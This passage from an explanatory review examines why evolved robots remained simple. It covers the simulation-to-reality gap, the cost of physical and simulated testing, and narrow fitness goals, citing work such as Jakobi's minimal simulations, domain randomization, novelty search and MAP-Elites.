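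1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and model it, if only roughly.
2. Change every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next, so that a controller which depends on any of them is unreliable.
3. Change the base set as well, by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.
4. Score each controller by its average over several trials, so that selection favours reliable ones.

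A controller that does well in every trial should then depend on nothing outside the base set and tolerate errors in the model of the base set. Jakobi argued that these two conditions are together sufficient for transfer. He also claimed that such variation would produce controllers that meet both conditions, which he called the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, even a very crude "minimal simulation" can produce controllers that work in reality.

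He tested this with the Khepera, a wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. The robot had to drive along a corridor, pass a lamp on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. Instead of modelling the junction, Jakobi's simulator turned the robot 90 degrees at the end of the first corridor and placed it in the middle of a second. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high, low or random in different trials, so that controllers could not rely on them. He also varied the width of the corridors, the length of the lit section and the way the robot drifted as it moved. The simulator took about 300 lines of code. One of the evolved controllers made the correct turn in all 60 trials in real mazes of three widths.

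In a second experiment, a camera-equipped robot on an overhead gantry had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square under disco lights. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. This was strong evidence that a simulator does not have to be realistic, but the extra variation made evolution harder. Jakobi first tried the type of controller that had evolved for the same task in an earlier experiment on the real robot, but it failed in run after run in the minimal simulation, and he had to replace it.

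The experimenter must also decide in advance which interactions the robot may use. The Sussex researchers had argued for evolution because it would make such foresight unnecessary. Jakobi accepted that his method prevented evolution from using features of the real world that the experimenter had not considered. He thought it could still produce complex behaviour, because a controller for a long maze needs no more interactions than one for a single junction. That is true of mazes, but a walking robot's base set has to include contact between its feet and the ground, which is where Golem's simulator failed. Jakobi did evolve a controller for a real eight-legged robot, but Mouret and colleagues objected that he had given no general method for choosing what to vary and by how much, and that this choice is particularly hard for legged robots.

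### The transferability approach

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed the transferability approach, which keeps an ordinary simulator but estimates where it is wrong. They tested it on the four-legged robot whose gaits they had mapped.

The computer evolves a population of 40 gaits for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, the experimenters choose the gait that differs most from the others, run it on the physical robot, and compare its path with the simulated path. The computer uses these comparisons to estimate how well any other gait would transfer. The estimate is an average of the known results, giving more weight to gaits that resemble the new one in simulated distance covered, average body height and final heading. Selection then favours gaits that both score well in simulation and are estimated to transfer well. At the end, the experimenters take the fastest gait whose estimated transferability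 is above a threshold they have set.

With about ten tests on the robot, the method found gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and reality. These gaits also went further on the physical robot than gaits from any of the alternatives, which included evolving gaits directly on the robot with 20 tests and improving the best gait from simulation on the robot in ten small steps.

Learning where a simulator fails can be much easier than correcting it. If all high-frequency gaits transfer badly, for example, researchers can avoid them by limiting frequency, without modelling how the robot slips. But the method also restricts the search. The best possible gait on the robot covered about 150 centimetres, and the method did not find it. It cannot be expected to find behaviour that depends on effects the simulator models badly, even when those effects would help the real robot. The test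 was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions, while an evolved neural network can have hundreds of parameters.

### The comparison on robot swarms

These remedies did not solve the problem for evolutionary robotics in general. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested nine methods that evolve neural networks, from a very basic one to some of the most advanced. Each method had to produce controllers for a swarm of 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots about seven centimetres across. The swarm had five missions, including gathering on one of two black areas and travelling back and forth between a food source and a nest.

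Each method produced ten controllers for each mission, using up to 200,000 simulation runs per controller. All the methods used the standard precautions of adding noise and randomising the starting conditions. For comparison, the team included a random walk and a controller from Chocolate, a program that chooses from six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards light, and six conditions for switching between them.

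In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. On the physical robots, the networks from all nine evolutionary methods lost so much performance that they were at best marginally better than the random walk. The advanced methods had no real advantage over the basic one. Chocolate's controllers lost much less and did significantly better than all the evolved networks.

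Hasselmann and colleagues described the failure as a kind of overfitting. A neural network is flexible enough to adapt to peculiarities of the simulator, while a combination of six fixed behaviours is not. They regarded the simulator as reasonably accurate because the random walk scored about the same in simulation and reality. That is weak evidence, since a random walk has not been selected for anything and small simulator errors may hardly affect its score. Chocolate's result is stronger evidence, because its controllers came from a search in the same simulator and still worked on the same robots. Mauro Birattari, a co-author of the paper, had helped to develop Chocolate, but all the methods had the same number of simulation runs.

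Judging by the videos, the designs failed partly because real robots got stuck against walls and each other, while simulated ones slid past. The simulator also treated all 20 robots as identical, although their real sensors and motors differed slightly. Jakobi's third step would have required randomly varying both friction and the individual robots. Noise and random starting positions alone did not prepare the networks for either difference.

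According to *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms*, evolved neural networks do not appear to scale up to realistic swarm applications, and the reality gap is one of the main causes.

### Domain randomization

The reality gap explains the weak performance of many physical robots better than it explains the field's overall lack of progress. Sims's creatures and most of their successors also stayed simple, even though they existed only in simulation, where the reality gap does not apply.

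Other researchers used reinforcement learning to transfer much harder skills from simulation to physical robots. In this method, a controller tries actions in a simulator and a program adjusts it to obtain more reward, usually by gradient-based learning instead of evolution. To prepare the controller for a physical robot, engineers use domain randomization. Between attempts, they randomly change properties of the simulated world such as masses, friction, motor strength and delays. A controller that copes with all these versions is more likely to cope with the real world. Domain randomization is essentially Jakobi's 1997 proposal applied on a much larger scale.

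In 2018 OpenAI used domain randomization to train a controller for a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. The hand had to turn a block to a requested orientation, then to another, up to 50 times in a row without dropping it. In ten trials on the physical hand, the median was 13 successful rotations, compared with zero for a controller trained without randomization. The skill had transferred, but the physical hand still did much worse than the simulated one, which usually completed all 50. The controller also had a memory, which let it adjust to the particular hand it was operating, whereas Golem's robots had no memory of that kind and no sensors.

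Legged robots soon followed. In 2019 a group led from ETH Zurich trained walking controllers in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, after using measurements from the real motors to improve the simulated ones. By 2020 ANYmal could cross mud, snow and rubble, although its simulated training included only rigid ground. Dogger, the four-legged robot of 2026, is a later example of successful transfer.

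Fast whole-body movement was still difficult to transfer from simulation to humanoid robots in 2025. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia developed a method called ASAP, which trains a controller in simulation and runs it on the robot. It then uses the recorded differences between simulated and real movement to train a model that corrects the simulator, and continues training the controller in the corrected simulator. Like the transferability approach, ASAP needs tests on the physical robot. These tests strained the robot, and the researchers limited the correction to the ankles on the real humanoid.

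Domain randomization also protects only against errors in the properties that designers think to vary. OpenAI's team trained the robot hand to turn a ball as well as a block. This worked in simulation, but the physical hand managed only a few rotations in a row. The team suggested that this might be because it had not randomised the properties that affect rolling. Mouret and colleagues had raised the same difficulty about Jakobi's method. Randomization also requires more simulation, because each controller has to practise under many conditions. Jakobi gave every candidate in the T-maze ten trials, and OpenAI's hand needed about a hundred years of simulated experience.

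## Second explanation: each test cost too much

Evolution finds good designs by testing many bad ones, so the number of tests researchers can run limits what it can find. On this explanation, evolved robots stayed simple because each test took too much time or money for researchers to run enough of them to evolve more complicated ones.

The argument goes back to *Challenges in Evolving Controllers for Physical Robots* (Matarić and Cliff, 1996). As Jakobi summarised it, testing candidates becomes impractical for complex robots, both on a physical robot and in simulation. A physical robot moves in real time, so evolving anything on it takes too long. A simulator is faster for simple robots, but Matarić and Cliff expected it to lose that advantage with complex ones. They assumed that evolved behaviour transfers to a physical robot only if the simulator has been carefully checked against measurements.

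### The Khepera experiment

Matarić and Cliff cited an experiment with the Khepera, the small wheeled robot that Jakobi later used in his mazes. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, describe how they evolved its controller entirely on the physical robot. The robot had to drive around a closed corridor 8 to 12 centimetres wide without hitting the walls. Its controller was a small neural network that connected eight infrared sensors to two wheels. The fitness function was:

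Φ = *V* × (1 − √Δ*v*) × (1 − *i*)

Here *V* is the average speed of the wheels, Δ*v* is the difference between their speeds, and *i* is the reading of the most active sensor, which rises near a wall. All three range from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still, spins on the spot or stays close to a wall has at least one factor near zero. The robot measured all three values itself, so nobody had to watch and score it.

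Each of the 80 candidates in a generation controlled the robot for 80 actions of 0.3 seconds, or 24 seconds. The robot then drove at random speeds for five seconds, so that the next candidate did not start from the good or bad position where the last one had finished. At 29 seconds per candidate, a generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations took 65 hours.

By about the 50th generation, the best controllers drove smooth laps without touching anything. Later ones also coped with unfamiliar objects, different lighting and other Khepera robots. But avoiding walls is easy, and a simple hand-designed controller could already do it. Jakobi doubted that the approach could scale up to behaviour that took thousands or even millions of generations to evolve. At 39 minutes per generation, 10,000 generations would take about nine months, and a million would take about 74 years. These figures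 are only illustrative, because nobody knew how many generations a more capable robot would need.

### Why harder tasks cost so much more

The time an evolutionary run takes on one robot is roughly:

time = population × generations × trials per candidate × seconds per trial

For the Khepera, this is 80 × 100 × 1 × 29 = 232,000 seconds, or a little over 64 hours.

A harder task usually raises several of these factors at once. Trials get longer, because a robot that must fetch an object and bring it back can do little of the task in 24 seconds. Each candidate needs more trials, because one success may be luck and because it must cope with different objects and starting positions. A larger controller has more parameters to set, which tends to require a larger population or more generations. If trials are ten times as long, each candidate needs ten of them, and the run takes ten times as many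 generations, the total time rises a thousandfold, and the Khepera's 65 hours would become more than seven years.

Because the four factors are multiplied together, computers that are a hundred times faster let researchers raise all four by only about threefold each.

In a simulator, each second of a trial can also take more computing time. Floreano and Mondada wrote in 1994 that using a real camera was still much faster than simulating the camera, the scene in front of it and the resulting image. They added that a realistic simulator could occupy specialised programmers for months and cost more than a robot. Simulated evolution could take a very long time even without cameras. According to Discover's *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart*, a study by the roboticist Josh Bongard would have taken 50 to 100 years on a single computer. Bongard had required each controller to work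 across widely varying body shapes.

### Wear, resets and new bodies

Physical tests have other problems that the formula leaves out. Jakobi pointed out that someone or something has to return the robot to its starting position, batteries run down, a power cable is not always possible, and machines break under continuous rough use. The Khepera avoided most of these problems. It weighed 70 grams, its cable had rotating contacts, and it ran reliably for weeks even though it spent most of that time colliding with things. Floreano and Mondada thought few other robots of the time would have survived this.

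Larger robots were harder to keep running. *Lessons Learned from Real-World Experiments with DyRET* (Nygaard, Nordmoen and colleagues, 2019) describes several years of work with a four-legged robot at the University of Oslo. When the team strengthened a part that had broken, the next weakest part often failed instead. The robot's joints also performed worse as the motors heated up, so a gait could score badly just because it was tested late.

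Evolving bodies is slower still, because someone has to build each one. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben (2021) made a rough estimate, assuming 12 hours to make a robot, ten seconds to install a controller and one minute for a test. Testing 1,000 new controllers on one robot would then take less than a day, but testing 1,000 new robots would take about 501 days.

### Attempts to evolve robots in hardware

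Researchers can avoid building new bodies by using a robot that can adjust its own, such as the Oslo robot, which has motors that lengthen its legs. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, evolved its gait and leg lengths at two supply voltages, the lower of which reduced the speed and torque of the joints by about 20 per cent. For each voltage they made three runs of eight generations with eight candidates each, a total of 192 tests of up to a minute. Gaits that had evolved at the higher voltage lost 38 per cent of their speed at the lower one. Evolving the robot at the lower voltage produced different combinations of gait and leg length that did about as well as the originals at low and moderate speeds.

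*Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (Nygaard, Howard and Glette, 2020) reports six runs of about an hour each. In a later experiment, ten runs of just under two hours each produced significantly different bodies for two types of carpet.

These runs were short because the engineers had limited the genotype to ten numbers, eight for the gait and two for the legs. The robot also had a more flexible controller, but the team used it only in simulation because it needed too many tests to find a stable gait. This is direct evidence that limits on physical testing kept at least some evolved robots simple.

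Other groups did build new bodies. Eiben describes a robot fish project in which making each generation by hand took days to weeks. In 2015 Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida used a robot arm to glue cube-shaped modules together, and evolved 100 robots over ten generations. The robots improved, but each had only a few cubes and took its commands from an external computer.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, run by several British universities and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, tried to automate the production of more complicated robots with wheels, legs and sensors. *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics* (Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's machine, RoboFab, which prints a robot's skeleton before a robot arm attaches the other parts. Assembly takes only three to six minutes, but printing takes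 about four hours and cooling another 25 minutes.

The project evolved robots to explore a walled arena with 64 floor tiles, and scored them by the share of tiles they visited. In each of four rounds, the computer evolved 500 designs in simulation and the team built five of them, for a total of 20 robots. They tested each robot ten times with its simulated controller, tried 80 variations of that controller, and tested the best one ten more times. Average performance with the simulated controllers rose from the first round to the second and fell in the third, but four rounds are too few to show a reliable trend.

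RoboFab assembled 11 of the 20 robots without a fault. The other nine had problems such as loose cables or parts that the arm failed to grip, so a person had to supervise. Buchanan and colleagues estimated that one machine with one printer could make about ten robots a week, or 1,000 in 23 months. With two machines and more printers, 1,000 robots would take four months. At ten a week, building the roughly 24,000 new creatures in one of Sims's 100-generation runs would take about 46 years.

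In 2021, Eiben expected systems that would build, train and test robots in one place to exist within five to ten years. In 2026, researchers still relied on simulation to evolve complicated bodies. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026), Guo, Zhang and colleagues used only simulation to evolve robots that grasp and turn objects, and built five of them from parts costing $370 to $579 each. Without simulation, they wrote, evolution remains "prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots".

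### When simulation became cheap

Matarić and Cliff were therefore right about physical tests, but their prediction about simulators has held up less well. Most robot simulators once ran on ordinary processors, which handle a limited number of robots at a time. In 2021 Nvidia introduced Isaac Gym, which runs thousands of simulated robots side by side on a graphics processor (GPU). It puts them all in one large scene, prevents them from touching each other, and calculates the movement of many parts at once. The learning program runs on the same chip, so the computer does not lose time copying data between processors.

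Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) report in *Isaac Gym* that this made training 100 to 1,000 times faster than the usual arrangement. On one GPU, the four-legged robot ANYmal learned to walk in simulation in under two minutes, and a humanoid learned in four. They also repeated OpenAI's robot hand experiment. OpenAI had used 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs for 30 hours to train one type of controller. Training on a single newer GPU reached similar performance in about an hour. By 2025 this way of training was routine. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025), for example, describes 4,096 copies of a football robot learning to jump at the same time.

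By a rough calculation, one such GPU runs simulations about 90 times as fast as the supercomputer behind Sims's *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994). Sims's machine ran up to 30,000 tests of ten seconds each, or about three and a half days of simulated time, in about three hours. That is about 28 times faster than real time. Makoviychuk and colleagues report "hundreds of thousands of steps per second" for complicated tasks such as handling a cube. If this means 300,000, and a simulated second takes 120 steps, as it does for the football robot, the GPU runs 2,500 times faster than real time and would provide about ten months of experience in three hours. The true ratio could easily be three times higher or lower, and the modern robots are more complicated to simulate than most of Sims's creatures.

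Simulators kept their speed advantage for walking and for handling simple objects because the price of computing fell faster than the computing needs of these simulations grew. Domain randomization also weakened the assumption that simulators must keep getting more accurate.

If the computing needed for tests had been the main obstacle, evolved bodies should have improved as simulation became faster. Taylor and Massey could already repeat Sims's runs on a single desktop computer in 2000, but evolved creatures did not become noticeably more complex in the years that followed, so limited computing cannot be the whole explanation. It is plausible that the extra computing available in the 2000s was still too little, since it let each factor in the formula grow only slightly. This is less plausible for the years after simulators became fast enough to train a walking robot in minutes.

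### Where the extra computing went

Simulation that took little compute helped controllers more than bodies, partly because of how researchers used it. The table below compares the amount of experience in four runs. The figure for the run by Guo and colleagues is calculated from their training settings.

| Run | Candidates | Experience per candidate | Total experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera, 1994 (physical robot) | 8,000 controllers | 24 seconds | 2.2 days |
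| Sims, 1994 | up to 30,000 creatures | 10 seconds | up to 3.5 days |
| OpenAI's hand, 2018 | one controller | about 100 years | about 100 years |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | up to 2,240 bodies | 81 days | nearly 500 years at most |

The 2026 run had a population of 32 and lasted 70 generations. Each body had to learn five tasks, including turning an object, picking one up and hanging from a bar. For each task, a controller learned from scratch on 4,096 simulated copies of the body at once. The run used up to about 50,000 times as much simulated experience as Sims's, but tested fewer than a tenth as many candidates.

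When engineers train a robot with a fixed body, all the practice improves one controller, which they keep. In the 2026 run, most of the practice served only to measure how good a body was, and the computer then discarded both the body and its controller. Ten-second tests like Sims's would have taken far less computing time, but a body with an untrained controller would have shown little of what it could do.

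The extra practice produced better robots. The best evolved hand had two working fingers. Its physical version turned 15 objects it had not trained on, at an average of 1.39 radians per second (about 13 turns a minute). The best previous design from an automatic search had averaged 0.74. A human-like robot hand trained the same way could turn only one of the 15 objects, and slowly. But the tasks needed no planning, and the evolved robots were fixed in place, so they could handle only what was within reach.

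Other results from the same work show when more tests help. In the run with five tasks, one design led from about generation 11 to generation 55. The design that replaced it had one fewer segment on its long finger and one more on its short finger, and could do all five tasks at least partly. It would not have been found if the run had stopped after 50 generations.

In separate runs, Guo and colleagues compared different genotypes on the task of turning objects. Their genotype gave similar bodies similar codes, so a small mutation usually produced a related body. When they replaced it with a common alternative that lacked this property, evolution quickly got stuck on a poor design. The simulator and training method were the same, so tests that took little computation were not enough for the search to succeed.

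## Third explanation: the goals were too narrow

Most evolved robots had a single task, usually to travel as far as possible over flat ground, and their fitness functions measured nothing else. *Evolutionary Robotics*, the 2015 review, described the field's choice of tasks and environments as largely ad hoc. Some researchers think such goals kept the robots simple, no matter how good the simulators were or how many tests they allowed. Rewarding progress towards a single goal can lead evolution into a dead end, and an easy goal gives complicated robots no advantage over simple ones.

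### Bootstrapping and deception

Selection works only if some candidates score higher than others. Suppose a robot has to find balls and carry them to a box, and its score is the number of balls it delivers. Random controllers almost never deliver one, so the whole first generation scores zero and the computer can only choose parents at random. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. If one random controller in a million delivers a ball, testing 10,000 of them gives about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that does. The Golem project had a mild form of the problem, because its early machines usually could not move.

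Experimenters can give partial credit, for example for getting closer to a ball. But partial credit can cause deception, in which following the fitness function leads away from the solution. Suppose a maze's exit is ten metres north of the start. A corridor runs directly north but ends at a wall two metres short of the exit. The only open route goes four metres south and then round the outside. If fitness is closeness to the exit at the end of the test, a robot that drives into the dead end finishes two metres away, while one that reaches the first bend of the open route finishes 14 metres away. Selection favours the robot in the dead end, and most of its mutated offspring stop along the same wall, so extra computing mainly produces more robots that stop there.

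An experimenter who knows the maze can remove the deception by measuring distance along the open route, but for harder goals nobody knows the route in advance. Lehman and Stanley (2011) therefore argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that ambitious goals are more likely to be deceptive. One of their examples is a two-legged robot learning to walk. Scoring it by distance favours controllers that fall forwards as far as possible. Walking needs a rhythmic leg movement, but a robot that has only just acquired one still falls over, so selection discards it.

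Researchers had often dealt with this by training a population on a series of gradually harder tasks. Lehman and Stanley objected that designing the series requires knowing the intermediate steps, which may be impossible for ambitious goals.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley proposed ignoring the goal during selection and copying the candidates whose behaviour differs most from anything seen before. They first described the method, novelty search, in 2008. The experimenter decides which aspects of behaviour to record, such as where a robot ends up. The novelty of a candidate *x* is then its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours on record:

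ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [*d*(*x*, μ₁) + *d*(*x*, μ₂) + … + *d*(*x*, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones, and *d* measures how much two behaviours differ. If *k* is 3 and a robot stops in a dead end where three others have stopped 2, 3 and 4 centimetres away, its novelty is 3. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, with its nearest neighbours 50, 60 and 70 centimetres away, scores 60. Candidates whose novelty exceeds a set threshold enter the archive permanently, which makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored. The only purpose of checking whether a candidate has reached the goal is to determine when to stop the search.

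Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for new behaviours is better than trying every controller, because many controllers produce the same behaviour, which leaves far fewer behaviours to find. Once a population of two-legged robots has found the few simple ways of falling over, a robot can do something new only by staying upright for longer.

They tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes with deceptive dead ends. All the robots' neural networks started small and could gain neurons and connections by mutation. One set of runs selected robots for the novelty of their final position, another for their closeness to the goal, and a third at random. They also tried the harder maze with two of its outer walls removed.

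| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Novelty search took about 18,000 evaluations on average to solve the medium maze, while the ordinary fitness function, which rewarded closeness to the goal, took about 56,000. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random, even with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

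Novelty search depends heavily on its surroundings. In the open maze, which had two walls missing, a robot could keep reaching new positions forever by driving off into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. The choice of what to record matters too. Recording a robot's final position may have helped novelty search, because that position is closely related to the goal of reaching a certain place. Lehman and Stanley therefore tried recording 200 positions along each robot's path, which allows vastly more distinct behaviours, and the method still solved the hard maze reliably. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs.

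In the walking experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to travel as far as it could, and its only sensors detected whether each foot touched the ground. Lehman and Stanley set no distance that counted as success. Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots averaged 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with selection for distance. Only three of the 50 distance runs produced a robot that went further than four metres. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with selection for distance.

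These results show that a reasonable-looking goal can make a search fail, but methods that pursue a goal can still produce walking. Reinforcement learning, which pursues one, taught the simulated humanoid in Isaac Gym to walk. Engineers usually reward such a robot for staying upright and moving smoothly, as well as for distance. Designing that reward takes some knowledge of how walking works, which people have, although evolution was supposed to make it unnecessary. Lehman and Stanley themselves warned against concluding that novelty search is better in general. It does not tend to improve a solution once it finds one, and they suggested using an ordinary fitness function for that.

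### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different designs and also try to make each one good. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and a few features in which the designs should vary, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid of cells.
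2. The computer generates random designs, tests them, and places each one in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the best.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the design there, and tests the copy.
4. It finds the cell that matches the copy's own features. The copy takes that cell if it is empty or if the copy performs better than the design already there. Otherwise the computer discards the copy.
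5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has used up its budget of tests.

A tall, heavy robot therefore competes only with other tall, heavy robots. This can help with deception, because a slow design survives if it is the fastest of its kind, and its descendants may do well in a distant cell. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four designs in one experiment and found that the lines of descent crossed large parts of the grid.

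Mouret and Clune also used MAP-Elites to evolve simulated soft robots built from up to 1,000 voxels. A grid of 128 × 128 cells sorted the robots by the share of the body made of stiff "bone" and the share of the available space that the body filled. A single run produced a wide range of walkers, from fast, flexible ones like rabbits to slow, heavy-shelled ones like turtles. Ordinary evolution had produced that kind of variety only across separate runs. But the fastest robot from MAP-Elites was not significantly faster than the fastest from the ordinary algorithms. The comparison was small, with eight finished runs of MAP-Elites against seven and five of the others, and Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary.

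Finding a variety of good designs also takes a great many evaluations. Mouret (2018) acknowledges this about MAP-Elites in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, and proposes a version that needs fewer by exploiting what good designs have in common.

### The damaged hexapod

The best-known use of MAP-Elites helped a six-legged robot recover from damage. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) starts from the observation that an injured animal quickly finds a way to limp, while a damaged robot usually needs a plan that engineers prepared for that exact fault.

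Their robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described its gait. In simulation, MAP-Elites searched for the fastest gait in each cell of a six-dimensional grid. Each dimension was the share of time one leg spent on the ground, in five steps from never to always, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million evaluations, which took around two weeks on one computer, the search had found gaits for about 13,000 cells. It used more than 1,300 times as many evaluations as one of Sims's runs.

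When the physical robot slows down, its computer picks a promising gait from the grid, and the robot tries it for a few seconds. The computer compares the measured speed with the simulated one and corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait fails because it relies on a broken leg, the computer also lowers its predictions for other gaits that use the leg in the same way. It chooses the next gait by balancing high predicted speed against uncertainty. The search stops when a gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed the computer now predicts for any gait.

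Cully and colleagues compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

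With a damaged leg or missing legs, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find a working gait. The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison here because it assumes six working legs. A stronger comparison is the same kind of trial-and-error search run directly on the 36 numbers, without the grid. That search did not find working gaits, so the robot needed the variety that evolution had collected in advance.

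This is strong evidence that searching for many behaviours can be more useful than searching for one, but weaker evidence that narrow goals kept robots simple. All 13,000 gaits are ways for the same hand-designed body to walk, and the engineers decided which differences between gaits counted.

### Harder environments

A body needs only a few blocks and a regular push to cross flat ground, which may be why evolution produced little more. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, tested this idea by evolving simulated creatures on flat ground and in 49 "icy" environments, where rows of slippery blocks covered the ground and a creature could push itself forward only by reaching into the gaps between them. The height of the slippery blocks and the width of the gaps varied from 2.5 centimetres to 1.6 metres.

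Each creature consisted of an evolved shape and its mirror image, connected by joints. Auerbach and Bongard measured a body's complexity by how unpredictably its surface curvature varied, so smooth or regular shapes scored low. They ran evolution 100 times in each icy environment and did 100 matching runs on flat ground for each one.

When Auerbach and Bongard selected only for distance, bodies became more complex both on flat ground and in icy environments, but the icy environments did not consistently produce more complexity. The increase was faster than in control runs with random selection, so even flat ground favoured some complexity. When they also selected for simple bodies, so that complexity counted against a creature, many icy environments produced significantly more complex bodies than flat ground did. Where the blocks were tall and far apart, however, the creatures got trapped.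 No shape helped them move, so only simplicity improved their score, and their bodies became simpler than on flat ground.

A harder environment can therefore favour complexity, but only under certain conditions. The extra complexity was also limited to the body's outline. Every creature still had two mirrored halves and a very simple controller.

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, asked whether harder environments produce more capable bodies. They evolved simulated animals with jointed limbs on flat ground, on rough ground with random hills, steps and rubble, and on similar rough ground where the animal also had to push a box to a target. Each animal learned to control its body by reinforcement learning, and each run trained about 4,000 bodies.

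Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each setting and had them learn eight new tasks from scratch. The bodies that had evolved with rough ground and a box did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight. When all had only a fifth as much practice, the bodies from both harder settings did better than the flat-ground bodies on every task. Some of the bodies that had evolved to push a box had pincer-like arms at the front.

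This is the best support for the claim that single tasks on flat ground held evolution back. Yet the bodies from all three settings had similar masses and about the same number of independent joint movements, around 16. Varied goals made the bodies more useful without making them more complicated to control. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020), in *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, likewise found that some changes in the surroundings affected simulated modular robots more than others.

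### Tierra and Avida

If fixed goals were the main obstacle, evolution without them should keep producing new kinds of organism. Tierra, Ray's system of self-copying programs, had no goal beyond survival and reproduction. It started with a program 80 instructions long. Shorter versions soon evolved, and so did parasites, which were too short to copy themselves and used the copying instructions of other programs. Some hosts then became immune, and new parasites evolved in response.

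But Lehman and Stanley write that Tierra and similar systems all eventually struggle to produce anything new. According to *Creativity in Evolution* (2001), the innovations in such systems were fairly restricted even where new, successful programs kept appearing. The paper attributes this to designers concentrating on how individuals copy themselves and giving little thought to the environment or to how individuals could interact. Programs in Tierra could do little except copy themselves faster or exploit another program's copying.

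Avida, a later system modelled on Tierra, gave programs more to do. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown (1994) placed programs on a two-dimensional grid, where each interacted only with its neighbours, and bred some that could do simple computations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complicated abilities evolve. Programs received extra processing time for performing any of nine logical operations, and harder operations earned more. The hardest, called "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and marks where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers rewarded all nine operations, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only "equals".

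The experiment clearly demonstrates the bootstrap problem and how rewards for simpler abilities can solve it. But people had chosen all nine operations and set the reward for each, so a program that could perform all of them had no further operation to gain from. Avida could therefore produce complexity up to the level its designers had provided for.

### Measuring continuing novelty

Any population of mutating programs keeps producing new genotypes, most of them useless, so counting new genotypes does not show whether evolution has levelled off. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, proposed counting only the innovations that last. Each component, such as a gene, has a counter that goes up while it remains in use. Harmful or useless genes usually disappear before their counters get high. If new genes keep reaching high counts, evolution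 is still producing useful innovations.

But some genes survive by luck, so a later version of the test also runs a "shadow" copy of the system in which births and deaths happen at the same rate but selection is random. Only components that last longer than luck would explain count as adaptive. The test tracks the number of components, their average accumulated activity, and the rate at which new ones pass the threshold. These measures classify a system's adaptive activity as absent, bounded, or unbounded. The fossil record showed unbounded activity, but Echo, an ecological simulation by the computer scientist John Holland, did not.

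In 2001 Geb, an artificial world whose inhabitants have evolving neural networks, became the first autonomous artificial system reported to pass the test. Other researchers built very simple models specifically to pass it, and some of these succeeded. Lehman and Stanley point out that none of these systems appears to approach the diversity or complexity of natural evolution. The test can detect that useful novelties keep arriving, but it does not distinguish a new kind of organism from another small improvement. A finite run also cannot prove that activity will never level off.

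### Brooks's missing ingredient

In *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay in Nature, Brooks (2001) wrote that researchers could simulate fluids, planets and nuclear explosions accurately, but their models of living systems never worked as well as the real ones. He suggested that the models might have a few wrong parameters or be too simple, that computers might be too slow, or that the models might lack something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined.

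Brooks thought wrong parameters were an unlikely explanation, because someone would probably have found better ones by accident. He also doubted that models of so many different parts of biology were all too simple. He took a lack of computing power more seriously. The chess program Deep Blue used much the same method as programs from the 1960s, but it examined 200 million moves per second instead of a few thousand, and it seemed to Garry Kasparov to have a plan.

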